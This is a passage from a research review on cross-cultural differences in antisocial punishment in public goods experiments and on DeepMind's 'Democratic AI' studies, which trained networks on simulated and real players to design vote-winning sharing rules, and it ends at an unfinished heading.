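Suppose a student in Muscat pays to punish a full contributor. The student may dislike being outdone, a lasting preference that would hold in any city. Or the student may strike first because they expect the others to cheat or attack, a belief that could be wrong. Or the student may have learned not to look like an easy target to strangers, a habit that serves people well where courts and police offer little protection. All three motives would look the same in one round of the game, but they would lead to different reactions when conditions change.

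| What changes | Lasting preference | Belief about others | Habit suited to weak courts and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can assign deduction points | Players may express the dislike in another way, for example by voting against a rule that rewards generosity | Players who held back for fear of punishment contribute more | Players may go on holding back if they distrust whoever runs the new rule |
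| Players learn that most others cooperate | Punishment continues or increases | Punishment falls within a few rounds | Punishment falls slowly, if at all |
| Players live for years under courts they trust | Punishment continues | Punishment falls as soon as expectations change | Punishment fades gradually |

Beliefs affect contributions. Suleiman and Samid found that the option to punish raised contributions mainly among players who punished only free riders or nobody. More than half of those players' increase came in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished. They conclude that punishment works less by deterring free riders than researchers had assumed. This conclusion is too strong because they sorted players by what they did once punishment was possible, so a would-be free rider who contributed because of the threat would be counted as a contributor. The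 first-round increase does show that people acted on their expectations, though some of it may come from restarting the game.

Sylwester and colleagues report similar evidence from Gächter and Herrmann, who ran single-round games in Switzerland and Russia. Participants in both countries accurately predicted the level of antisocial punishment. In Russia the option to punish lowered contributions, mainly because the most generous players gave less.

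Beliefs about others explain the punishment itself less well. In Philippsen and colleagues' first experiment, participants told to expect cooperation cooperated more themselves (70% of the time, against 56%), but those who defected also punished cooperators more. If antisocial punishment came from expecting the worst of others, it should have fallen. This suggests that some people have a preference for punishing cooperators, as does the fact that Önes and Putterman's players kept punishing in the final rounds. But the preference may not be fixed, since half of the players who began by punishing both cooperators and defectors stopped doing so within ten rounds. In a US experiment that Sylwester and colleagues cite, punishment almost disappeared once players could also pay to reward one another.

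The 16-city data can't distinguish a preference for punishing contributors from a habit of doing so. Each student played in one city, under the institutions they had grown up with, and either a preference or a habit would lead a player who punishes contributors today to do so again tomorrow. The main evidence for habit is the correlation with the rule of law, which has the weaknesses already described.

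The experiment did change one rule, which was whether players could assign deduction points. When they couldn't, students in Muscat contributed as much as those in Boston, so whatever led them to punish contributors did not stop them from contributing. Students in Athens contributed little even when no one could be punished, so fear of punishment can't explain it. But players never voted on a rule that pays generous players more, which is where a dislike of generosity would be most likely to matter.

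## Do the differences hold up in other studies, and are they cultural?

The evidence from the 16 cities comes from a single game that students played before 2008. Boston and Muscat might differ because of what people learn while growing up there, but the gap could also reflect which students signed up or appear only under that game's rules. *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) describes cultural beliefs as information that people share and learn from one another. If punishment norms are cultural in this way, the differences should also appear in other games, among people who aren't students, and in what people say about punishment when no money is at stake.

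### Experiments with farmers, herders and foragers

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports experiments with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. The populations included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, fishing communities on Colombia's Pacific coast and residents of Missouri. The stake in each game was one day's local wage, and everyone played anonymously and only once.

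In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the first player's offer, which leaves both with nothing. The second player decided beforehand which offers to refuse, from 0% to 100% of the money in steps of 10 percentage points. In another game, a bystander could punish someone for how they had divided the money. Suppose the divider keeps $90 of $100 and gives the recipient $10. The bystander starts with $50 and can pay $10 to take $30 from the divider.

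In every population, more people punished as the split became less equal, but overall willingness to punish varied widely between populations. Overall, 56.5% of people refused an offer of 10%, but the share was below 15% in five populations and above 60% in four. About two-thirds of bystanders paid to punish a divider who kept everything. That share ranged from about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to more than 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya.

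To earn the most, a proposer should therefore have offered 10% in eight of the populations and 50% in two. Henrich and colleagues conclude that "the same institutional forms may function quite differently in different populations".

Neither game has a common fund, so nobody could punish a contributor. The nearest equivalent is refusing an offer of more than half. In 6 of the 14 populations of non-students, refusals became more common as offers rose from 50% to 100%, and in two of them about half the players or more refused even the whole sum. Much as in the 16 cities, every population punished stinginess, but only some punished generosity. However, students in the 16 cities punished free riders to a similar degree everywhere, whereas the share of bystanders who punished complete selfishness varied threefold between populations. This may be because these populations had a wider range of ways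 of life, but the games also differ.

The Au of Papua New Guinea, the Hadza and the Tsimane had all played another version of the ultimatum game in earlier research, with largely the same results, so their unusual behaviour is unlikely to have arisen by chance on one field visit.

### Trust and the effect of punishment

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, asked why punishment raises contributions more in some places than in others. They compared two predictions. One is that punishment matters most where trust is low, because people there may expect others to contribute only under threat. The other is that it works best where trust is high, because people can count on one another to contribute and to punish those who don't.

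Their analysis combined 83 studies from 18 countries. According to the news report *Punishment promotes human cooperation when people trust each other* (2013), punishment promoted cooperation more strongly in the high-trust societies. This fits the results from the 16 cities but may not independently confirm them, since the 83 studies may well include that experiment. Alsobay and colleagues object more generally that such analyses combine experiments with different procedures, rules and players, and that studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

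Cooperation seems to vary less across societies than the effect of punishment does. In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues combined experiments on cooperation among strangers and found similar levels in every society. They suggest that earlier research had exaggerated the differences. Average contributions in the 16 cities also varied less without punishment than with it.

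### Judgements about punishment in 57 countries

Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people about ten short scenarios, such as somebody depleting a shared resource, listening to music on headphones at a funeral, or attacking a man who has insulted his mother. Participants rated how appropriate each act was, and then how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid them in future or do nothing.

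Almost everywhere, the worse people judged an act to be, the more appropriate they found it to respond with an angry remark, gossip or avoidance. Within the average country, the rating of the act correlated at −0.77 with the rating of an angry remark, −0.67 with that of gossip and −0.39 with that of avoidance.

The highest-rated response was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in 31. People in countries with higher median incomes approved less of physical confrontation (correlation −0.67) and more of gossip (0.58). Countries can't simply be ranked from lenient to harsh, because those that disapprove of one sanction often favour another. Laboratory games usually offer only one sanction, an anonymous fine, and players who rarely use it may come from places where people enforce norms through gossip instead.

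All ten scenarios involve behaviour that somebody might object to, and none involves punishing a person for being generous. The survey therefore supports the idea that punishment norms differ between countries, but it can't confirm the differences in antisocial punishment. It also measured opinions rather than observed behaviour. In countries where participants rated a response as more appropriate, they tended to report using it more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60, but these were self-reports.

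### Signs that people learn these norms

A stable difference between countries could come from people reacting to bad courts or low incomes rather than from shared beliefs. Henrich and colleagues tested part of this by recording each player's sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth. Together these explained 15.8% of the variation in the lowest offer that people would accept. The population a person belonged to explained 34.4% on its own, so the populations did not differ merely because some were richer or better educated.

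The children of immigrants provide a more direct test, because they grow up under the courts and police of their parents' new country. Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems*, describe a study by Enke in which people whose parents came from countries with strong extended-family ties were more inclined than other children of immigrants to favour punishment by the victim over punishment by outsiders. Parents seem to have passed on a preference that the new country's institutions did not erase. But the study concerns who should punish, so it doesn't show that people inherit a habit of punishing contributors.

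Molho and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that each compared punishment in at least two societies, using the same method in each society. They found much more agreement that societies differ than agreement on why. For example, several researchers expected individualistic societies to punish less. An eight-country study and the 57-country survey supported this, but a 76-country survey and an analysis of ultimatum games found no link between individualism and punishment. Results on community size also conflict.

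In one of the 28 studies, House and colleagues ran punishment experiments with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. Children everywhere punished selfish people more than generous ones, and they agreed more consistently that punishing generosity was wrong than that punishing selfishness was right. Among the students in the 16 cities, by contrast, punishment of contributors varied most. If upbringing causes that variation, its effects may appear only in adolescence or later, or only in games where the punisher has a stake.

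Written accounts by anthropologists cover societies that no experimenter has visited. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded passages about 60 largely non-industrial societies. They counted a type of punishment as present if at least two passages described it and two coders agreed on each. By this standard, about 94% of the societies had punishment by people other than the victim, and 67% had punishment by the victim. Societies with strong kinship ties had more punishment on behalf of relatives, while those with more specialised work and more political organisation had more punishment on behalf of the wider community. An earlier analysis of 131 societies, which Molho and colleagues review, found that fines and other material penalties were more common where people stored food and kept animals,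 and that executions were more common where societies had social ranks. However, anthropologists may leave a common practice unrecorded, so a missing description is weak evidence that people didn't punish in that way.

Otto offers a theory of how such differences could last. A threat of revenge deters cheats only if people expect victims to carry it out, and victims will make the sacrifice revenge requires only if it benefits them later. The same goes for spreading word of a cheat's reputation. Several arrangements can therefore sustain themselves, and shared beliefs help determine which one a society settles on. In Otto's model, revenge becomes more likely where people believe an insult must be answered to restore honour and where they give more weight to the future. Reputation matters more where people give less weight to the future and feel moral duties mainly towards their own group.

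Otto tested these predictions on 128 preindustrial societies, partly by inferring their beliefs from folklore, and on survey data from 272 regions in 46 countries. Both datasets supported the theory. Comparing regions improves on treating each country as a single case, but the evidence is still correlational, and Otto acknowledges that beliefs, institutions and economic conditions affect one another. The theory is also about punishing cheats, so it does not directly explain why a student would punish someone who had just contributed 20 tokens.

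### Changing the game instead of the players

A rival explanation is that the differences come mostly from the rules of the game. Alsobay and colleagues tested how much the effect of punishment changed when only the rules changed. They varied 14 features of the game, including whether players could punish, and sampled 360 combinations with 7,100 online participants. For each combination with punishment, they ran an otherwise identical game without it.

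To compare games with different stakes, they calculated what they call normalised efficiency:

$$\text{normalised efficiency} = \frac{E_{\text{group}} - E_{\text{none}}}{E_{\text{all}} - E_{\text{none}}}$$

$E_{\text{group}}$ is what the group earned after all punishments and rewards. Without punishments or rewards, the group would have earned $E_{\text{none}}$ if nobody had contributed and $E_{\text{all}}$ if everyone had contributed everything. A score of 0 means the group did no better than if nobody had contributed, and 1 means it gained as much as possible from the fund.

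In the four-player game with 20 tokens each, $E_{\text{none}}$ is 80 and $E_{\text{all}}$ is 128. Three full contributors and a free rider earn 116 if nobody punishes, for a score of 36/48, or 0.75. With the same contributions, the group earns 80 and the score falls to 0 if each contributor spends 3 tokens on punishing the free rider. If the free rider also spends 3 tokens on punishing each contributor, the group earns 44 and the score is −0.75.

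On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money but lowered normalised efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. The effect on efficiency varied widely between games. In one set of similar games, punishment cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44, a fall of 44%. In another, it raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43%. In a second wave of 20 new pairs of games, with 8 to 12 groups in most conditions, the effect ranged from a 44% fall to a 29% gain.

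These extremes probably overstate what design can do. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation in the measured effects came from real differences between the games, and the rest from sampling error. The largest and smallest of 20 noisy estimates will usually be further apart than the true effects. Still, the pattern was regular enough to predict. A statistical model given a new game's rules, and how groups had done without punishment, explained 53% of the variation in efficiency with punishment, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 academics.

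The researchers tested which features mattered by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | How it changed the effect of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players can chat | 60% | Chat made punishment more beneficial |
| Whether the money starts in the fund or in players' hands | 18% | Starting in the fund helped if players could contribute any amount, but hurt if they had to give all or nothing |
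| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games helped only when players could chat |
| Whether players can reward one another | 4.6% | Rewards made punishment more beneficial |
| Damage done per coin spent on punishing | About 0 | No clear effect |

Whether players had to give all or nothing and whether they could see one another's earnings also ranked high. Chat may help because it lets players agree on what to expect of one another and whom to punish.

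None of this can explain why Boston and Muscat differed, because Herrmann and colleagues used the same rules in both. But their results may not generalise, because they compared the cities in only one version of the game, where players could not chat, kept their money unless they chose to contribute it, and never learned who had punished them. If students in Muscat could talk before they played, they might stop punishing contributors, or do so just as often. The gap between the cities could shrink, grow or change direction under other rules.

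Differences in experimental design cast more doubt on comparisons between separate studies. If experimenters in high-trust countries happened to use longer games or let players talk more often, punishment would seem to work better there even if the people were no different.

The results also don't show that design matters more than population. Most participants were fluent English speakers from the USA, the UK and Canada, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The rest came from a panel on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers say that they held population constant and that hardly anyone has studied how population and design interact. They also measured payoffs, whereas the main comparison between the 16 cities was of contributions. In that comparison, the change in contributions when players could punish ranged from −4% to +46% of a player's money, so the same rules produced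 large differences between cities too.

In the experiment, whether punishment helped depended on the version of the game, even among English speakers recruited online. A punishment norm therefore can't be treated as a fixed quantity that any public goods game would reveal.

### Differences between countries and within them

National averages can differ even when most of the variation is between people in the same country. In the experiments by Henrich and colleagues, differences between populations accounted for 34% of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept, 38% of the variation in bystanders' punishment, and only 17% of the variation in the highest offer people would accept. Most of the variation was therefore within populations, although Otto cites this study, among others, for the claim that cultural background predominantly explains behaviour in cross-national experiments.

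Even if country explains only a small share of the variation between individuals, it can matter a great deal to groups. Suppose 20% of people in one country punish both free riders and contributors, and 50% do so in another. Bruhin and colleagues estimated shares close to these for different sets of the 16 cities. Country would then explain only about 10% of the variation between individuals, and two people picked at random, one from each country, would be alike in this respect half the time. But a random group of four would include at least two such punishers 18% of the time in the first country and 69% of the time in the second.

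Some evidence suggests that one city can represent a country. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed students in more than one city in 10 countries, and people who were not full-time students in 31 countries. The differences between cities, and between students and others, tended to be much smaller than the differences between countries. Henrich and colleagues found no detectable difference between rural and urban residents of Missouri. In the 16-city study, average contributions with punishment in the two Swiss cities differed by only half a token.

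This offers some reassurance about using Athens to represent Greece, but Eriksson and colleagues surveyed people in cities with universities, so they could have missed differences between town and country or between social classes. Molho and colleagues cite research in 27 Chinese provinces in which people from rice-farming regions were less willing to punish a dishonest friend than people from wheat-farming regions. They also report that a history of herding is associated with a greater willingness to punish, both across countries and across regions within a country. A sample from Chengdu could not show these regional differences.

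Henrich and colleagues left their American students out of the comparisons between populations because behaviour in experimental games keeps changing through the university years and levels off only in the mid-twenties. If people settle into adult habits at different ages in different places, the gaps between the undergraduates in the 16 cities could be larger or smaller than the gaps between adults.

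### Replications and newer data

Nobody appears to have repeated the 16-city experiment with new players in the same cities. Andrews reanalysed the original data, but a reanalysis can only correct an interpretation, not show whether other students would have behaved the same way. The closest thing to a repetition is Gächter and Herrmann's experiment at four sites in Russia and Switzerland, which Molho and colleagues list among the studies with similar results on antisocial punishment.

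In a related 2006 experiment, 84 participants in one laboratory could choose between groups with and without the option to reward and punish one another. They increasingly moved to the groups with this option, and those groups did better. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories for *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. The results met every criterion for a successful replication in five laboratories and were weaker, but in the same direction, in the other two. The strength of the results can therefore vary between European cities even when the experiment is the same, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact position of any one of the 16 cities.

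None of the newest studies repeated the 16-city experiment. Otto used surveys and historical records, Garfield and colleagues used anthropologists' accounts, and Alsobay and colleagues did not compare societies. The students who played in the 16 cities are now around 40. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that norms about punishment shift as countries grow richer, although a survey taken at one time can't show such a change. If they are right, today's students in Athens or Muscat may treat contributors differently from those who played before 2008.

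## How did an AI design a sharing rule, and whose preferences did it learn?

In the 16 cities, the experimenters always divided the fund equally and let players punish one another. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, kept the groups of four and the return of 0.4 but removed punishment and varied how the fund was divided. They trained a small neural network to find a division that players would vote for, rather than picking one they considered fair themselves. They call the method "Democratic AI" and the resulting sharing rule the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM).

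### The game and the vote

Each group has one randomly chosen head player, who receives 10 coins every round, and three tail players, who all receive the same smaller or equal amount of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. These endowments stay fixed throughout the game. Players put any whole number of their coins into the fund, and the experimenters multiply the total by 1.6 and divide it according to the rule in force. Everyone then sees what each player contributed and received.

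Each session lasted 34 rounds. The group played ten practice rounds with equal division, then ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, in an order that varied between groups. Each player then voted for one of the two rules, and the group played four final rounds. Players knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B." Nobody told them how either referee worked, so they had to judge from the contributions and payouts on the screen.

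The final rounds paid real money, which gave players a reason to vote for the rule they preferred. Each group's vote worked as a lottery, so if three of the four players chose A, the group had a 75% chance of playing under A. The majority that Koster and colleagues report for HCRM is a majority of all votes cast across many groups.

### Three rival rules

The researchers compared HCRM with the three sharing rules introduced earlier, which divide the fund equally, by coins contributed, or by the fraction of their own coins that players contribute. They named the rules after positions in political philosophy. Let $e_i$ be player $i$'s endowment, $c_i$ the same player's contribution and $C$ the sum of all four contributions. The payout $y_i$ from the fund is then

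$$\text{strict egalitarian:}\quad y_i = \frac{1.6\,C}{4}$$

$$\text{libertarian:}\quad y_i = 1.6\,c_i$$

$$\text{liberal egalitarian:}\quad y_i = 1.6\,C \times \frac{c_i/e_i}{c_1/e_1 + c_2/e_2 + c_3/e_3 + c_4/e_4}$$

Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not for the advantages they start with, so their rule counts fractions instead of coins.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player contributes 5 coins, and each tail player contributes all 4. The 17 coins grow to 27.2.

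| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player would have earned more by keeping everything. If the tail players contribute all their coins, the head player ends the round with 10 coins by giving nothing, 8.9 by giving 5 and 8.8 by giving all 10. Keeping everything also hurts the tail players, who each receive 6.4 coins instead of the 8.8 they would get if the head player gave everything.

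The problem goes away when the tail players are richer. If each tail player has $e$ coins and all four players contribute everything, each receives a quarter of the fund, which is $0.4\,(10 + 3e)$ coins. This exceeds the head player's original 10 coins only if $e$ is above 5, so the head player gains from full contribution when the tail players have 6, 8 or 10 coins each, but not when they have 2 or 4.

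Real players' behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. In a first experiment with 756 people, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute under the liberal egalitarian rule, while the head player's contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less when the others were poorer. Under strict egalitarian division, contributions declined over the ten rounds, as they usually do in public goods games. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule widens the gap between head and tail players.

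Anyone designing a rule to win votes therefore faces a conflict. There are three tail players for every head player, so moving money to the tail players should be popular. But if the rule takes too much from the head player, the head player stops contributing and there is less money to redistribute.

### Training the network on imitation players

A neural network needs millions of practice games to learn a rule like this, far too many to play with people. The researchers therefore first trained virtual players, neural networks that imitate how participants contribute, on 4,809 ten-round games from earlier pilot experiments. A virtual player takes in the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players in one round and gives a probability for each possible contribution in the next. These networks are recurrent, meaning they carry information forward from earlier rounds, so a virtual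 player can react to the whole game so far.

Koster and colleagues report in the preprint's supplement that in nearly half of the pilot games, at least one person dropped out and a program that contributed at random took over. The researchers did not train virtual players to copy the program, but the remaining people in those games were reacting to it.

The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot experiments, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to their endowments, so the researchers set the probability of voting for rule A over rule B at

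$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)\right]}$$

Here $R_A$ is the player's payout divided by the player's endowment, summed over the ten rounds under A, and $R_B$ is the same sum under B. The player votes for A half the time if the two sums are equal, and 80% of the time if A pays one endowment more over the ten rounds.

The head player's endowment is 10 coins. In groups where each tail player has 4 coins, winning over the head player therefore takes two and a half times as many coins as winning over a tail player. Where each tail player has 2, it takes five times as many. The formula thus adds to the advantage that tail players already have in numbers. The main limit on redistribution is that virtual head players, like real ones, contribute less when the rule pays them badly.

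The formula is a simplification, and the later votes support it only in part. In the main experiments, payout relative to endowment was the only measure that predicted votes in every comparison with a rival rule. But in the comparisons with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the absolute number of coins was a statistically clearer predictor. Koster and colleagues did find that varying the figure of 1.4 over a wide range led to similar sharing rules.

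To find a strong opponent for the network, the researchers defined a family of rules with two adjustable settings. One determines whether a rule measures contributions in coins or as fractions of endowments, and the other determines how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than the others' average. All three rivals belong to this family. In a tournament among virtual players, the liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others, sometimes narrowly. It won 53.3% of the virtual votes against the libertarian rule and 50.6% against an even mixture of the two.

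The network that sets the shares is simpler than the virtual players. For each of the four players, it receives only the current round's endowment, contribution and the ratio between the two, which makes 12 numbers. It outputs four shares that add up to one. It has no memory of earlier rounds, and a player's seat does not affect their share.

In each training step, the researchers simulated 512 games under the network's rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, and counted the 2,048 resulting votes. An algorithm then adjusted the network slightly so that its rule would have won more votes. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, with votes as the reward. After 10,000 steps and about 10 million games, the researchers froze the network and tested its rule on new people. They used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the cycle until they arrived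 at HCRM.

### What HCRM does

Because the network has no memory, its rule can be drawn as a map that shows the head player's share of the fund for every combination of contributions. Over most of the map, HCRM resembles the liberal egalitarian rule and rewards people for the fraction of their coins they contribute. The main difference is that HCRM returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their coins.

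If a head player contributes 3 of 10 coins while the tail players each contribute all 4 of their coins, the liberal egalitarian rule pays the head player 9% of the fund, or 2.2 coins. HCRM pays the head player almost nothing and gives the difference to the tail players. It can't reduce every player's share at once, because the four shares must add up to one, so if all four players contribute little, they still divide the whole fund.

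HCRM thus penalises free riders, and Koster and colleagues conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that can do so. Training alone can't establish that, because the virtual voters considered only their own payouts. They may have voted for the threshold simply because it led others to contribute more.

Real players' answers are somewhat better evidence. After voting, they compared the two referees on seven points. The strongest predictor of their vote, by far, was which referee they expected to do better under personally, but they also tended to vote for the one they considered fairer or better at encouraging collaboration. These ratings may partly reflect a general liking for the referee they had just chosen. Players even rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than strict egalitarian division, under which the referee did nothing.

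### How people voted

HCRM won more than half of the votes against every rival. The overall percentages below come from the text of the published article. The head and tail columns use the counts that Koster and Balaguer, its joint first authors, give for each type of group. These columns leave out groups in which everyone had 10 coins.

| Rival to HCRM | Votes for HCRM, all players | Head players in unequal groups | Tail players in unequal groups |
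|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 44% | 72% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 22% | 77% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% | 71% | 56% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% | 45% | 69% |

Some of the published vote totals disagree slightly, but the differences don't change the winner of any comparison. For the liberal egalitarian comparison, the article and the preprint's text both give 951 votes out of 1,744, but the preprint's table adds up to 1,768. For the libertarian comparison, the article's text gives 450 out of 740 (60.8%), but its detailed counts add up to 450 out of 716 (62.8%). Each gap is 24 votes, and the article's reporting form mentions 48 participants who never voted, so the 60.8% figure seems to count 24 nonvoters as votes against HCRM. For the contest with human referees, the preprint gives 63.3% and the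 article's detailed counts give 63.0%.

The split between head and tail players matters more. HCRM beat the libertarian rule because tail players outnumbered head players. When endowments were unequal, about four-fifths of head players preferred the libertarian rule. A majority still preferred HCRM, but it consisted largely of players whom HCRM favours.

The liberal egalitarian rule was much harder to beat. In head-to-head votes, HCRM took 64.5% when everyone had 10 coins, but 51.8% across all the unequal groups and only 46% when the tail players had 2 coins each. So HCRM had only a slight lead when the choice of rule involved a conflict between rich and poor. Most of that lead came from head players, while tail players split almost evenly.

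HCRM did well even in equal groups, where all endowments are the same. In these groups, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, and both already return 1.6 coins for every coin a player puts in. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that HCRM paid generous players even more than that, which presumably helped people who did not know the rule learn sooner that contributing pays.

The virtual players gave HCRM between 51% and 52% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, while real players gave it between 46% and 64.5%, depending on the level. The simulation was good enough to find a rule that won overall, but it poorly predicted which people would like that rule, even though the researchers had modelled it on similar players in the same game.

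### Rational players and human referees

To test whether the human data mattered, the researchers trained a second network on simulated rational players. These players adjusted their contributions after each round in the direction that would raise their own earnings, rather than imitating people. They voted by the same formula as the earlier virtual players.

When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule paid the tail players and gave the head player little. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and groups earned less than they did under HCRM. Overall, 57.2% of the 736 participants preferred HCRM. When endowments were equal, 47.9% preferred it, so neither rule had a clear advantage.

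Two networks with the same design and goal learned very different sharing rules when one was trained on imitations of people and the other on an economic theory of how people behave. This is the study's best evidence that a sharing rule depends on the players used to train it. The experiment doesn't show how much the rule would change if the imitations were based on a different population.

The researchers also tested whether people could replace the network. They recruited 61 former players and trained each for 30 to 60 minutes to divide the fund among virtual players. These human referees then divided the fund for new groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and earned £2 for every vote they received. Players did not know which referee was human, and the researchers delayed HCRM's decisions so that it would not win merely by being faster.

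The human referees gave less weight to contributions than HCRM did. They were more reluctant to give the head player a very low payout, and they gave too little to tail players who had contributed most of what they had. As Koster and colleagues acknowledge, the referees had practised on only a few games, though they had a lifetime's experience of sharing with other people. Head players slightly preferred the human referees, but only 56 head players voted.

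### Who the players were

All of these votes came from people who do short tasks online for money. Koster and colleagues recruited them through the websites Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, advertising the game to users in the UK and the USA. The first three experiments had 4,776 participants, not counting those who supplied the pilot data.

The researchers recorded no personal information about the players, so nobody can check whether they resembled the British or American public in age, income or politics, or whether British and American players voted alike. In the 16-city experiment, the student groups in Nottingham and Boston were among the three with the least antisocial punishment, so the two countries that supplied the votes are near one end of the range described earlier.

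In the article's reporting form, Koster and Balaguer describe the players as a convenience sample and write that the experiment "makes no claims about a specific effect in relation to any population". They claim to have demonstrated a method that could capture the behaviour of any group a researcher recruits. On that reading, a city with different norms would need its own data and training, and whether HCRM itself would win there is a separate question.

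Both the players' and the researchers' preferences shaped the rule. Koster and colleagues say their method spares AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from choosing a goal for the system. It does spare them from deciding what a fair division is, but they still decided whom to recruit and which rule the network had to beat. They also decided that each person's vote should count equally and that virtual voters should care only about their own payouts. In the preprint's supplement, they acknowledge choosing the rule to beat and treat that choice as one way people keep control of the process.

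### Later versions

Members of the same team soon tried to avoid some of these choices. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) started from a random sharing rule and trained it without a rival. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the one it preferred. The games differed only because people behaved differently in them, but the votes still showed which outcomes people liked.

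The researchers trained virtual players on these data, including a voting model that could use what all four players gave and received. They then trained the network to win elections against copies of itself and tested the improved rule on new people. After seven of these cycles, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000, further training brought no meaningful gain.

The final rule resembled HCRM and also had a threshold below which contributions earned almost nothing, although the researchers used only about a quarter as many games. It won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of statistical significance (p < 0.06). The similarity suggests that the threshold did not depend on the particular opponent or voting formula in the original study. However, Balaguer and colleagues also recruited their players through a crowdsourcing platform, so the threshold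 could still depend on how people on such platforms play.

They also found that people changed their behaviour as the rule changed. Virtual players trained on the first two cycles predicted contributions in the fourth cycle about 23% less accurately than those whose training included that cycle. Tacchetti and colleagues call the general problem a paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but can't see how people behave under that rule until it is in place.

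In the next major experiment, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained the network to make money for the players instead of winning their votes. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* describes a game in which four players depend on a pool of 200 units that carries over from round to round. A planner hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200, and the game ends if it empties.

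Simple rules for dividing the pool mostly failed. When the planner divided it equally, only 5% of groups lasted all 40 rounds. When it paid players in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% of groups lasted, but never with all four members still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on.

A network trained to maximise the players' total earnings did better. It kept 65% of groups going to the end, more than half of them with all four members. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer, and it divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

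The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. If the pool holds $R$ units, the planner divides the fraction $(R/200)^{22}$ of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. The planner divides about a third of the pool equally when it holds 190 units, and almost none when it holds 150.

In a further experiment, a retrained network earned players more money in total than the simple rule did, yet players clearly preferred the simple rule. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. It also left them with more equal earnings. The researchers had explained the simple rule to players but told them only the network's goal, so players may have preferred the simple rule partly because it had been explained to them.

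These players also came only from the UK and the USA, this time all recruited through Prolific, and the researchers again collected no demographic data. Koster and colleagues write that they do not know whether the results hold for other people.

More recent work has moved from small groups to networks. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a game in which neighbours share overlapping pools, and what players receive now affects how much they can contribute later. The planner's best policy depended on a player's position in the network. It protected players at the edge from poverty, rewarded those with a moderate number of connections for contributing, and redistributed resources from the best-connected to keep them from accumulating too much.

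### Majorities and "AI government"

In their 2022 article, Koster and colleagues raise the problem of majority tyranny, since a system trained to win votes can favour the many at the expense of the few. They consider this less acute in their game because the minority is the player with the most money. They set the endowments that way because, as they explain in DeepMind's summary, most societies also have a well-off minority.

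That defence applies only to this game. The training procedure counts votes without regard to who casts them, so it would work the same way if the outvoted player were the poorest or came from a community with different norms. Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could add terms that protect minorities to the network's goal, much as laws do. In the preprint's supplement, they mention limits that would guarantee fairness or shield specific groups, but they neither recommend nor test them.

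They also reject the idea that their results support "AI government", in which systems make policy without human intervention. They see Democratic AI as a research method that could suggest rules, while elected representatives would decide whether to adopt them. They leave open whether people would trust a rule they knew an AI had designed, and whether players would have voted differently if someone had explained the rules instead of leaving them to learn from experience. The 2025 experiment gives some reason to think explanations matter.

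In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues write that training a system on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They also warn that people who know their behaviour will train a rule may change how they play to influence it. They describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and note that researchers do not consider AI-designed rules ready for real-world use, especially for matters such as redistributing wealth.

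## Would the same sharing rule win in other societies?

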